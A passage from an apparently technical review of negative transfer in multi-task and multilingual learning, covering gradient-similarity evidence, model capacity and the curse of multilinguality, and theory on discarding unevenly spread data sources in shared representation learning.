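Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that the angle between two tasks' gradients is informative only if the tasks share training examples. Otherwise, a difference between the gradients may reflect different inputs instead of different tasks. They argue that researchers have been comparing gradients without meeting this condition.

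They tested this on properties of molecules, such as whether a compound is toxic in a particular way. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of molecules labeled for both, divided by the number labeled for at least one. They then gradually reduced the overlap and checked how well the similarity of the two tasks' gradients matched the correlation between their labels.

| Overlap | 100% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
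|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with label similarity | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Zhang and Cheng recommend an overlap of at least 40 per cent, and report that the typical overlap in standard collections of molecular data is about 8 per cent.

With full overlap, gradient similarity also predicted the benefit of joint training, with a correlation of 0.71 across 66 pairs of toxicity tasks. Pairs with the most similar gradients gained 2.3 per cent on average, while those with the least similar lost 1.8 per cent.

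The case for a strict threshold is weaker. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline at low overlap to their measure of how related two tasks are, the correlation between their labels, which becomes unreliable when few molecules have both. They also argue that gradients from entirely separate examples contain no information about how tasks are related, which can't be right in general. Suppose two tasks have identical correct answers and each trains on a random half of a large dataset. Both halves estimate the same average gradient, so the two gradients will point in nearly the same direction, showing that the tasks agree. Shared examples matter most when datasets are small or when the tasks' inputs differ systematically, as when laboratories test different compounds for different properties.

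Zhang and Cheng suggest that the lack of overlap explains seven years of inconsistent results in multi-task learning, but it can't explain all of them. Every image in CelebA and Cityscapes has labels for every task, and the special methods still did no better than a plain sum. Gradients may help predict which tasks to separate even if altering them doesn't make the tasks compatible.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-MTL*, similarly describe gradient conflict as often a symptom of negative transfer, not its root cause. They blame shared features that mix what the tasks need with irrelevant details such as lighting or background. In a simple linear model, an angle $\psi$ measures the mixing. They prove that for any method that only rebalances gradients, some task and some change in the irrelevant details will increase the error by at least a constant times

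$$\sin^2(\psi)\,\lVert\Sigma_{\text{new}} - \Sigma_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

where each $\Sigma$ describes how the irrelevant details vary. Their remedy is to split the shared features into two parts and let the heads use only the part meant for relevant information. The theorem compares errors before and after the images change, not with and without a second task, so it identifies a weakness of mixed features but doesn't show that sharing causes it.

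### Metal alloys

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, looked for several of these causes in one dataset. It contains 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 measurements of hardness and 840 records of whether an alloy forms a glass, nearly all from different alloys. Hard parameter sharing lowered $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model explains, from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness.

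A more elaborate shared network found 72 per cent of the glass-forming alloys, compared with 62 per cent for a separate network. But more of its positive predictions were wrong, and it was no better at ranking alloys by how likely they were to form a glass. It may have found more of the glass-forming alloys simply because it predicted glass formation more often.

Kang attributes the harm partly to conflicting gradients, but the measured cosines between the gradients were almost exactly zero. The abstract reports angles of 66 to 75 degrees, but these come from assumed formulas for the two properties, not from the network. Even those angles would not count as a conflict under Yu and colleagues' definition, which requires an angle above 90 degrees. By Zhang and Cheng's rule, gradients from such separate sets of alloys would be uninformative anyway.

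The amount of resistivity data had a much clearer effect on hardness.

| Resistivity examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 52,388 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ for hardness | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 0.756 | 0.668 |

Accuracy rose and then fell as the source grew, as it did in Yang and colleagues' regressions and text experiments.

The PCGrad results give some support to Kang's explanation. With a milder set of task weights, PCGrad raised $R^2$ from 0.761 to 0.855 for hardness but lowered it from 0.874 to 0.852 for resistivity. But when gradients are nearly at right angles, PCGrad changes little unless one is far larger than the other, and then it mainly gives the smaller one more weight. Kang didn't search for fixed weights that would have the same effect. It is also unclear whether PCGrad beat separate training, because a network trained only on hardness scored 0.832 in one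 experiment and 0.868 in another.

The result for resistivity was just as sensitive to the set-up. Joint training on the same three properties gave an $R^2$ of 0.842 in the main comparison, 0.874 with the milder weights and 0.897 in a later experiment. The separate network also achieved 0.897.

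## Multilingual models and limited capacity

Xin and colleagues improved translation into two languages at once by making the network deeper, which suggests that the languages had been competing for limited capacity. Multilingual models are well suited to testing this idea because a developer can add languages one at a time while keeping the model the same size. A language model also learns Finnish and Hindi in the same way, by predicting words, and the text in both can be clean, but it has to learn different words and grammar for each.

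### Adding languages to a model of fixed size

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared models covering 7 to 100 languages. Adding languages at first helped those with little text, especially when the added languages were similar and had more text. As the number of languages kept growing, overall performance fell. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality and explained it as dilution, since each added language leaves less capacity for the others. However, the total amount of text also changed with the number of languages.

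Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, used smaller models to look for the cause. For each of six languages, they trained one model on that language alone and another of the same design on that language and English. The single-language models did better in every language except Swahili. Their average F1 score for recognising names was 86.9, compared with 84.7 for the bilingual models. The largest drop was in Telugu, from 82.1 to 76.2, even though it had only 300,000 sentences, so languages with little text can be harmed too.

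Wang and colleagues then froze each bilingual model and worked out which parameters each language could do without. Many parameters that Arabic didn't need were important for English. Giving each language its own feedforward layers, which process each word's features separately, raised the average score to 86.5, almost the level of the single-language models. But it removed most of the transfer between languages. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to recognise names in English and tested them in the other language, the separate layers reduced the score from 57.4 to 13.8.

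Some of the original loss may have come from the vocabulary. Every model had 32,000 word pieces, which the bilingual models divided between two languages. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that multilingual models were worse than single-language ones at distinguishing the senses of ambiguous words in English and Spanish. The multilingual models also split more words into pieces and spread their internal features less evenly. Together with a measure of attention, these differences statistically accounted for the gap.

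### Translation models of four sizes

*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) tested the possible causes of interference separately. The experiments used 15 languages, each paired with English, and the data ranged from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech. The models had 11, 44, 176 or 704 million parameters, not counting word embeddings.

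When Spanish had 15.2 million examples, the model did about equally well on it whether the other language was French, Czech, Russian or Chinese. French helped more than Chinese only when Spanish had 118,000 examples. Dividing the same amount of non-Spanish data among 14 languages instead of one did no extra harm, and helped slightly when Spanish data were scarce.

Model size had a much larger effect. When Spanish made up a fifth of the training data, sharing severely harmed the two smaller models, did not harm the 176-million-parameter model, and clearly helped the largest. The size of the model relative to the data also mattered. A model four times as large, trained on four times as much Spanish data, went from gaining to losing at about the same proportion of other data as the smaller model did.

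A developer who cannot enlarge the model can change how often each language appears in training. The usual method picks examples from language $i$ with probability proportional to

$$\left(\frac{D_i}{D_1 + D_2 + \dots}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of examples in that language and $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=1$, Czech appears about 330 times as often as Gujarati. At $T=5$, a common choice, it appears only about three times as often. The table shows the quality of translation from English, measured by BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations.

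| Parameters | Czech alone | Czech shared, $T=1$ | Czech shared, $T=5$ | Gujarati alone | Gujarati shared, $T=1$ | Gujarati shared, $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 19.6 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 44 million | 22.1 | 20.3 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 13.5 |
| 176 million | 23.1 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| 704 million | 22.9 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 13.0 |

At $T=1$, the smallest shared model did worse than separate models of the same size on 13 of the 15 languages. The largest shared model beat the best separate model of any size on all 15, though the margins were small for languages with plenty of data. At $T=5$, the largest model fell behind on Czech again. Shaham and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen temperatures explain some earlier reports of severe interference.

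### 252 languages in small models

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) covered many more languages with much smaller models. They trained 1,989 single-language models and 8,454 multilingual ones, the largest with about 45 million parameters. Each multilingual model was trained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of text in one target language, plus text from either the ten languages most similar to it or the ten least similar, judged by grammar, geography and vocabulary.

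This design avoids two of the earlier problems. When other languages were added, the target language kept all its own text, and its words were still split into tokens the same way. Chang and colleagues also converted the results into the amount of target-language text that a single-language model would need to do equally well.

For languages with 1 million tokens, adding the best amount of text from other languages helped as much as adding 33 per cent more text in the target language if the other languages were similar to it, and 22 per cent more if they were dissimilar. Similarity of grammar explained most of this difference, and shared vocabulary explained little more. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages hurt as much as removing 63 per cent of the target-language text in the largest models and 88 per cent in the smallest.

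Surprisingly, adding similar languages harmed the languages with plenty of text slightly more than adding dissimilar ones did. The difference was statistically significant in 7 of 12 comparisons. A model trained on a billion tokens of Spanish may have little left to learn from Portuguese. That would explain why similarity stops helping, but not why similar languages do more harm than dissimilar ones.

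### How much larger the model has to be

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended the evidence to models with up to 8 billion parameters. From a series of runs with up to 50 languages, each with an equal share of the text, they fitted the following formula for the loss on one language:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A\,K^{0.11}}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens per language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The fraction with $P$ is the loss due to limited capacity, which rises as languages are added. The fraction with $D$ is the loss due to limited data, which falls slightly as languages are added, because what the model learns from one language helps it with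 the others.

With $P$ and $D$ fixed, adding a few languages therefore raises the loss only if the capacity term is more than about 36 per cent of the data term (0.04 divided by 0.11). A large enough model gains from the extra languages, as Shaham and colleagues found for machine translation.

Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages without any loss in performance requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then has 32 per cent less text. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation, so each added language needs almost as much computation as each existing one did. By the same formula, ten times as many languages would need a model about 1.75 times as large and 5.3 times as much text.

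Adding more text with each new language may not be enough to stop a shared model from getting worse. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that convert informal spelling to standard spelling. It found that performance with twelve languages was about 40 per cent below its peak when each language brought its own data, and about 52 per cent below when the total amount of data was fixed.

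A developer can also add parameters without making the model much slower. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 configurations with up to 32 experts and 200 languages. Expanding from 12 languages to 200, with the same amount of text per language, raised the loss on the original 12. This increase was 83 per cent smaller with 32 experts than with one, although the number of parameters used per token stayed about the same.

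This is strong evidence that the number of parameters matters, because the languages and their text were the same in both cases. But experts also let different languages use different parameters, so some of the improvement may come from sharing less. An average can hide harm to individual languages here too. In a typical case, many of the original languages were still worse off after Dag and colleagues had brought the average loss back to its original level.

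Their formula also accounts for repeated text, which matters because many languages have little training text. They tested it on a much larger model, trained on 200 languages for 68.7 billion tokens. Accounting for repetition roughly halved the prediction error.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hurts each of the others. They compared a model trained on the target language alone with one trained on equal amounts of the target and one other language. The transfer score is

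$$2 - \frac{d_{\text{two}}}{d_{\text{one}}}$$

where $d_{\text{one}}$ is the number of tokens the single-language model trained on and $d_{\text{two}}$ is the number the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss. A score of zero means that the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens in total, and so the same amount of target text. A score of −0.2 means that it needs 10 per cent more target text.

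The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so similar languages interfered with each other less but usually still slowed each other down. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language considered. Longpre and colleagues measured only about 90 of the scores directly and predicted the rest from how a multilingual model changed when they trained it further on one language.

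One language often helped another more than it was helped in return, and across all pairs the two amounts were almost uncorrelated. French and Spanish benefited each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi benefited unequally. Transfer scores improved with larger models and worsened with longer training, so they don't depend only on the two languages.

A shared script may help mainly because languages then share word pieces. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images and so have no word-piece vocabulary. Adding languages worsened results for the original four on all five tests, even though each language kept the same amount of data and computation. New languages in a familiar script did about as much harm as languages in new scripts. A larger model recovered the losses and had the best result on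 every test.

### Room for 7,000 languages

It is not obvious that limited capacity explains why adding languages can make a model worse. Bafna, Verma and colleagues prove that the vectors a model uses to represent meaning need hardly any extra dimensions to accommodate more languages (*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, 2026).

Their construction joins two vectors end to end. One, $z_c$, represents a concept such as "dog" and is the same in every language. The other, $u_\ell$, identifies the language. With $z_c$ of length 1 and $u_\ell$ of length $r$, the similarity of concept $c$ in language $\ell$ to concept $d$ in language $m$ is

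$$\frac{z_c\cdot z_d + u_\ell\cdot u_m}{1+r^2}$$

Within one language, $u_\ell\cdot u_\ell$ is always $r^2$, so if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, it is in German too. If the language vectors are similar enough to each other, "dog" is also closer to its German translation than to a word for any other concept. The number of dimensions needed to keep the language vectors distinct grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

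Bafna and colleagues conclude that the curse of multilinguality comes from training conditions. They trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups and found a consistent decline in four. The other four mostly kept the number of tokens high for the tested languages.

However, the theorem concerns only the vectors in which a model stores its results. A model also needs parameters to turn German words into those vectors, and it has to learn thousands of words for each language. The proof also assumes that every language expresses the same concepts with the same relationships. The theorem therefore shows that the width of the vectors need not limit the number of languages, but it doesn't show that a small network can learn them all.

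### Capacity and redundancy

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, tries to express competition for capacity in a single equation. Let $Z$ be the shared representation of an input and $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$ the correct labels for $T$ tasks on that input. Information, written $I$, is measured in bits. The total information that $Z$ provides about the labels, counted task by task, is

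$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z;Y_t) = I(Z;Y_1,\dots,Y_T) + R - \Delta$$

$I(Z;Y_1,\dots,Y_T)$ is the information $Z$ contains about all the labels together, without counting anything twice. $R$ is the redundancy, the number of bits the labels share. $\Delta$ is the redundancy that remains once $Z$ is known, which Khan interprets as unresolved interference.

Suppose there are two yes-or-no tasks and $Z$ has room for one bit. If the tasks always have the same answer, that bit is enough for both, and the total is $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. If the answers are unrelated, $R$ is zero and the total is at most 1. The total is zero if $Z$ records only whether the two answers agree, because $Z$ then contains one bit about the pair but nothing about either answer alone, and $\Delta$ is 1.

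If $Z$ can carry at most $C$ bits, the total cannot exceed $C + R$. Giving each of $T$ tasks at least $b$ bits therefore requires

$$C \ge Tb - R$$

When tasks are unrelated, capacity has to grow in proportion to their number, or some task will suffer.

Developers can instead divide the tasks into groups, each with its own representation and part of the total capacity. According to Khan, the gain over one representation for all tasks is

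$$\left(\Delta_{\text{all}} - \sum_k \Delta_k\right) - R_{\text{between}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the interference with one representation, $\Delta_k$ is the interference within group $k$, and $R_{\text{between}}$ is the redundancy between groups, which they can no longer exploit. Grouping helps if it reduces interference by more than this lost redundancy.

This condition is exact only if both designs contain the same amount of joint information about the labels, as when both fill their capacity with useful information. If the two identical tasks now have two bits of capacity, one shared representation can solve both, and so can two separate one-bit representations, so grouping makes no difference. But the formula gives a loss of one bit because it leaves out the joint information, which is one bit with sharing and two bits without.

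Khan tested the idea on GoEmotions, a collection of short texts, with twelve emotion labels as the tasks. Khan kept the language model BERT fixed and trained only small add-on modules called adapters. An adapter's rank, the number of directions it can use, served as a measure of capacity. Khan grouped emotions with similar gradients and gave each group its own adapter. The scores are average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

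| Total rank | One shared adapter | One adapter per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.744 | – |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Grouping clearly helped, and similarity-based groups beat random groups of the same sizes. But raising the shared adapter's rank from 4 to 32 didn't improve it, so the difficulty may have been in training rather than limited capacity. On eight standard language tasks, grouping raised the average score only from 0.712 to 0.723 at rank 8, and separate adapters for each task did at least as well as grouping at rank 16 and above.

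The theory measures what labels have in common but, as Khan acknowledges, it doesn't cover cases where tasks are informative only in combination. It also fits languages poorly, because its main equations assume that every input has a label for every task, whereas a sentence is normally in one language. Khan offers a version that treats the task as known, but then the representation of a Finnish sentence doesn't need to carry information about Hindi, so its capacity doesn't need to grow with the number of languages. This agrees with the theorem of Bafna and colleagues. Languages seem to compete mainly for the parameters that store what a model has learned, which Khan's $C$ doesn't measure.

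### Is capacity separate from relevance?

Limited capacity and low relevance are separate causes of negative transfer. In the translation experiments, sharing hurt most languages in the smallest model and helped all of them in the largest. The languages and sentences were the same for every model size, so relevance can't explain the difference.

A source takes up more capacity the less it overlaps with the target, and one that requires nothing new takes up no extra capacity, however small the model is. We would therefore expect similar languages to compete less for capacity. Longpre and colleagues found that they do, but Shaham and colleagues found little difference when data were plentiful, and Chang and colleagues found that similar languages competed slightly more. Similarity also determines how much training on one language can help with another, which matters most when the target has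 little text. These experiments may therefore be measuring a mixture of this benefit and competition for capacity.

Large multilingual models kept the benefit of sharing as their capacity grew, so they must still share some of what they learn across languages. Extra capacity has a different effect in linear regression, where a wide enough shared layer removes both the harm and the benefit of sharing.

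Making the model larger is also less certain to help when data sources give different answers to the same inputs, as synthetic and real data did in Dohmatob and colleagues' regressions. This problem mostly doesn't arise with languages, because the words in a sentence usually show which language it is in.

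## Discarding good sources that are unevenly spread

In the cases so far, the harmful sources had different correct answers from the target, had noisy labels or competed for limited capacity. Wang and colleagues' study of source screening, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, excludes all three causes. The sources have equally accurate labels, and their correct answers depend only on features in the shared representation, which has room for all the features they need. The sources differ only in which of these features they use.

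Wang and colleagues ask whether a learner can still get a better representation by discarding some of these sources. Hanneke and Kpotufe also gave an example where discarding most of the data was best, but their sources shared a single best classifier. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the sources share only their features and need different predictions.

### Regressions with shared directions

Suppose a delivery company wants to predict delivery times in 100 towns from 20 measurements. Each town has 50 records. In 90 towns, the times depend on a traffic index, which is a weighted sum of the measurements. In the other 10, they depend on a weather index, which is a different weighted sum. Nobody knows the weights in either index, or which index each town depends on. The company wants to learn both indexes, because a new town could depend on either.

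In general, source $i$ has labels

$$y = x^\top B\alpha_i + \varepsilon$$

The $k$ columns of $B$ are perpendicular directions of length one in the $d$-dimensional space of inputs, and together they form the shared representation. The head $\alpha_i$ is a list of $k$ numbers that gives the weight of each direction in source $i$. The diversity matrix averages the heads' products with themselves:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\alpha_i^\top$$

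Its eigenvalues, from $\lambda_1$ down to $\lambda_k$, show how strongly the sources represent each direction. If every head has length one, the eigenvalues add up to one, and they all equal $1/k$ when the sources are spread evenly. In the delivery example, the heads are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$.

The error of an estimated representation $\hat B$ is

$$\lVert \hat B\hat B^\top - BB^\top\rVert$$

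This is the sine of the largest angle between a direction in the true subspace and the estimated subspace. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 if the estimate misses some direction completely.

### Directions that no source uses

If all 100 towns depended only on traffic, $\lambda_2$ would be zero and the weights in the weather index would not affect the data. No method could then learn that index, even from unlimited records. As Niu and colleagues point out, learning $k$ directions therefore requires at least $k$ sources.

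Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, express this as a condition on how errors carry over from sources to targets. Let $E_i(\phi)$ be the lowest excess risk that any head can achieve on source $i$ with the representation $\phi$, and $E_T(\phi)$ the same for a target. The sources are diverse if there is a moderate number $\nu$ such that, for every representation and every possible target,

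$$E_T(\phi) \le \nu\,\frac{E_1(\phi)+\dots+E_M(\phi)}{M}$$

For linear heads of length one and standardised inputs, the smallest such $\nu$ is $1/\lambda_k$, which is 10 in the delivery example. A representation that misses the weather index has an excess risk of 1 in ten towns and 0 in the rest, so its average excess risk is 0.1, but its excess risk is 1 in a new town that depends on the weather. If no source uses the weather index, no finite $\nu$ is enough, because a representation can be perfect for every source but useless for the target. Xu and Tewari describe this as negative transfer.

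Nonlinear heads can make diversity much harder to achieve. Xu and Tewari consider heads that output zero unless the features point almost exactly in one direction. Each source then provides information about only a small region of the feature space, so the number of sources needed grows exponentially with the representation's dimension.

They also trained neural networks on a source task with several outputs, which can stand in for several sources. Spreading the same total of 4,000 labels over more outputs, and so over more directions, reduced both the average error on the target and its variation between runs.

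### Guarantees for uneven sources

In the method of Niu and colleagues, each source divides its examples into two halves and averages the label times the input within each half. With standardised inputs, both averages, $\bar z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$, equal $B\alpha_i$ plus random error. The learner then computes

$$Z = \sum_{i=1}^{M} n\,\bar z_i\tilde z_i^\top$$

and uses the $k$ strongest directions of $Z$ as the representation. The two halves have independent errors, so multiplying them avoids the noise-times-itself problem that Duchi and colleagues solved by multiplying different observations. Each source shares only two averages and keeps its raw data private.

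Niu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant times $\log^3(d+N)$ times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1} + \sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}\right)$$

They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_k} + \sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}\right)$$

The lower limit applies to normally distributed inputs and noise when $d$ and $M$ are larger than $k$ by a constant factor and $k$ is at least of order $\log M$.

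The terms with $M$ are identical and matter mainly when each source has very few examples. With a fixed total amount of data, Niu and colleagues recommend collecting it from fewer, larger sources if the alternative is a great many tiny ones. If $n\lambda_k$ is at least 1, the other terms are larger. These leading terms differ by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_k}$$

The factor is close to 1 when the sources cover all directions about equally, and the method is then as good as any, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With uneven coverage, its guarantee is weaker than the lower limit.

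The factor comes from comparing all the random error with the weakest signal. The largest part of the random error in $Z$ is about $\sqrt{Nd\lambda_1}$, and the signal in the weakest direction is $N\lambda_k$. Their ratio is the leading term of the guarantee, $\sqrt{d\lambda_1/N}\,/\lambda_k$.

### Keeping 20 sources out of 100

With all 100 towns, $N$ is 5,000. The random error is about $\sqrt{5{,}000\times 20\times 0.9} = 300$, and the signal for the weather index is $5{,}000\times 0.1 = 500$. The leading term is therefore $300/500 = 0.6$.

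If the company keeps the 10 weather towns but only 10 of the traffic towns, $N$ drops to 1,000 and both eigenvalues become 0.5. The random error is about $\sqrt{1{,}000\times 20\times 0.5} = 100$, while the signal for the weather index is still $1{,}000\times 0.5 = 500$. Discarding 80 per cent of the data has cut the leading term to 0.2, a third of its previous value.

The signal stays the same because all 500 records from the weather towns are still there. The discarded towns contained no information about the weather index, but they added random error to $Z$. The lower limit also stays the same, because even someone who knew which towns depended on the weather would have only those 500 records to estimate 20 weights, which gives an error of about $\sqrt{20/500} = 0.2$.

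The table shows what happens when the company keeps all 10 weather towns and different numbers of traffic towns, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Traffic towns | Total records | Leading term of the guarantee | Leading term of the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 13,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

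With 250 traffic towns, the guaranteed limit on the error is 1 or more, which is useless because the error can never exceed 1. Keeping only 5 traffic towns is also worse than keeping 10, because traffic then becomes the rare direction.

Wang and colleagues prove the general version for sources whose heads point in $k$ perpendicular directions. Cutting every group down to the size of the smallest one improves the leading term by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_k}$. (Their text gives the factor as $\lambda_1/\lambda_k$, but their formulas give the square root.)

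These calculations compare two upper bounds for one estimator, and a smaller bound doesn't prove a smaller error. The omitted factor of $\log^3(d+N)$ is about 620 for the full data, so the bounds don't predict the actual error in this example. The proof also covers the worst case, in which random error from the traffic towns falls entirely on the weather index. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026) have since proved sharper rates that depend on $\lambda_k$, not $\lambda_1$, in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*.

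### What the angle means for a target

A target's owner cares about prediction error, not angles. Cai and colleagues connect the two for a target with $m$ examples that fits its head by least squares. Its excess risk is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma^2 k}{m} + \lVert\beta\rVert^2\,s^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the label noise, $\beta$ holds the target's true coefficients and $s$ is the sine of the largest angle. A smaller angle therefore improves the guarantee for every target. But the largest angle is determined by the worst direction, and a particular target may not use that direction.

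In the delivery example, suppose the random error disturbs each index in proportion to the error divided by that index's signal. With all the towns, the traffic index has a signal of 4,500, so this ratio is $300/4{,}500$, or about 0.067. With the balanced subset, it is $100/500 = 0.2$. Squaring each ratio gives the approximate contribution to a new town's excess risk.

| New town depends on | All 100 towns | Balanced 20 towns |
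|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Weather | 0.360 | 0.040 |
| Average, if 90% depend on traffic | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Screening greatly helps the weather towns and hurts the traffic towns, but the average doesn't change. With two perpendicular directions, the average is the same with or without screening, whatever the proportions of the two kinds of town, as long as new towns resemble the old ones.

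This assumes that the full data do as badly on the weather index as the guarantee allows. If the error there were close to the lower limit of 0.2, the average with all the towns would be about 0.008, and screening would make it five times worse. The case for discarding sources is therefore strongest when future targets may rely on directions that are rare among the sources, or when the researcher wants to learn the directions themselves.

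### Admissible subsets

Heads usually don't fall into neat perpendicular groups, so Wang and colleagues define more generally what a good subset looks like. They assume that every head has length one. A subset is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- The largest eigenvalue of its diversity matrix is at most a constant multiple of the smallest.
- It contains about $kM\lambda_k$ sources, up to a constant factor.

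In the delivery example, $kM\lambda_k$ is $2\times 100\times 0.1 = 20$, the size of the balanced subset.

By their optimality theorem, training on an admissible subset alone achieves the best possible rate when all sources have the same number of examples $n$ and $\lambda_k$ is at least $1/n$. This is because, as in the example, an evenly spread subset of $kM\lambda_k$ sources provides about $M\lambda_k$ sources' worth of data on each direction, as much as the full collection provides on its weakest direction.

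Another theorem guarantees a balanced subset of at least this size if there are enough sources and $\lambda_1$ is at most a constant multiple of $1/k$. The strongest direction can then be only moderately stronger than average, but the weakest can be arbitrarily weak. For example, half of the directions could have eigenvalues near $2/k$ and the other half near zero.

However, some collections of sources meet these conditions and have no balanced subset. Suppose every town depends mostly on traffic and slightly on the weather, with a head of about $(0.995, 0.1)$ in half of the towns and $(0.995, -0.1)$ in the other half. The eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. In any subset, traffic accounts for 99 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues, so the largest is at least 99 times the smallest. This ratio grows without limit as the towns' dependence on the weather shrinks towards zero, and repeating the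 pattern over many pairs of directions gives the same result for larger $k$.

The proof fails because it builds the subset from groups of sources with nearly perpendicular heads, and such groups may not cover every direction. The optimality theorem is unaffected, since it applies only where an admissible subset exists. Screening can balance a collection if some sources rely mainly on the rare directions, but not if every source uses them only slightly.

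### Selecting sources with and without the true heads

Wang and colleagues give two versions of their selection algorithm. The first is for a learner who already knows every source's true head, which would not happen in practice. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of sources at random.
2. Check whether their heads are nearly perpendicular to each other, and draw again if they aren't.
3. Remove the sources that account for most of the remaining overlap, and set the others aside as a block.
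4. Repeat with the sources that are left, for up to about $M\lambda_k$ rounds, and combine the blocks.

The delivery example would have ten rounds. If each round selected one traffic town and one weather town, the result would be the balanced subset of twenty towns.

Wang and colleagues state that this version finds an admissible subset with any desired probability below one. That claim relies on the existence argument, so it has the same gap. The algorithm is also impractical as written because of the constant that sets the batch size. The constant can be at most about 0.0000012, and the batch size, which is the constant times a number no larger than $k$, has to be at least one source. The algorithm therefore returns an empty set unless $k$ is above roughly 820,000. The experiments used values of $k$ such as 3, 5, 6 and 7, so they must have used a much larger constant.

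The second version is for real data, where nobody knows the heads. It replaces each head with the sum of the source's two half-averages, $\bar z_i + \tilde z_i$, which on average equals $2B\alpha_i$. The angles between these vectors match the angles between the true heads, so the learner can compare sources before learning the representation.

The estimates are rough when sources are small. In the delivery example with a noise variance of 1, the average of a town's 50 products typically differs from the true vector, which has length 1, by about 0.9. Comparing two towns is easier than estimating either one. The dot product of their averages is about 1 if they depend on the same index and 0 if they don't, with a typical error of 0.3 to 0.4, so the learner will sort most but not all pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues offer this version as a heuristic, without proving that it finds an admissible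 subset.

### Nonlinear heads

The theory also covers some nonlinear models, in which the average label for an input $x$ is

$$h_i(B^\top x)$$

Here $h_i$ can be a different nonlinear function for each source. Examples include logistic regression and a network with one shared hidden layer. Niu and colleagues show that if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the averages of label times input still point into the shared subspace. Each source acts as if it had the linear head

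$$\alpha_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h_i(U)\,U\,]$$

where $U$ is a standard normal vector with $k$ entries. The same upper bound then applies, provided that $h_i$ doesn't change too steeply. Wang and colleagues use these effective heads in the diversity matrix, and their argument for training on an admissible subset carries over.

This estimator can't use some sources that contain plenty of information about the weather index. For example, if delivery times in a town depend on how far the index is from normal in either direction, then $h_i(u) = |u|$ and the effective head is zero, because positive and negative values cancel out. The requirement that every effective head has length one excludes such sources.

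This extension is consistent with Xu and Tewari's result that nonlinear heads can require exponentially many sources. Their result allows unusual input distributions and much more general representations, whereas the extension assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and the shared part of the model is linear.

### Simulations with three estimators

Wang and colleagues first tested screening on simulated regressions with 100 sources, 30 inputs and 6 shared directions. Each source had between 10 and 30 examples, too few to learn its coefficients alone. They compared the full collection with selected subsets, using three estimators of the shared subspace:

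- the split-average method of Niu and colleagues
- the method of Duchi and colleagues
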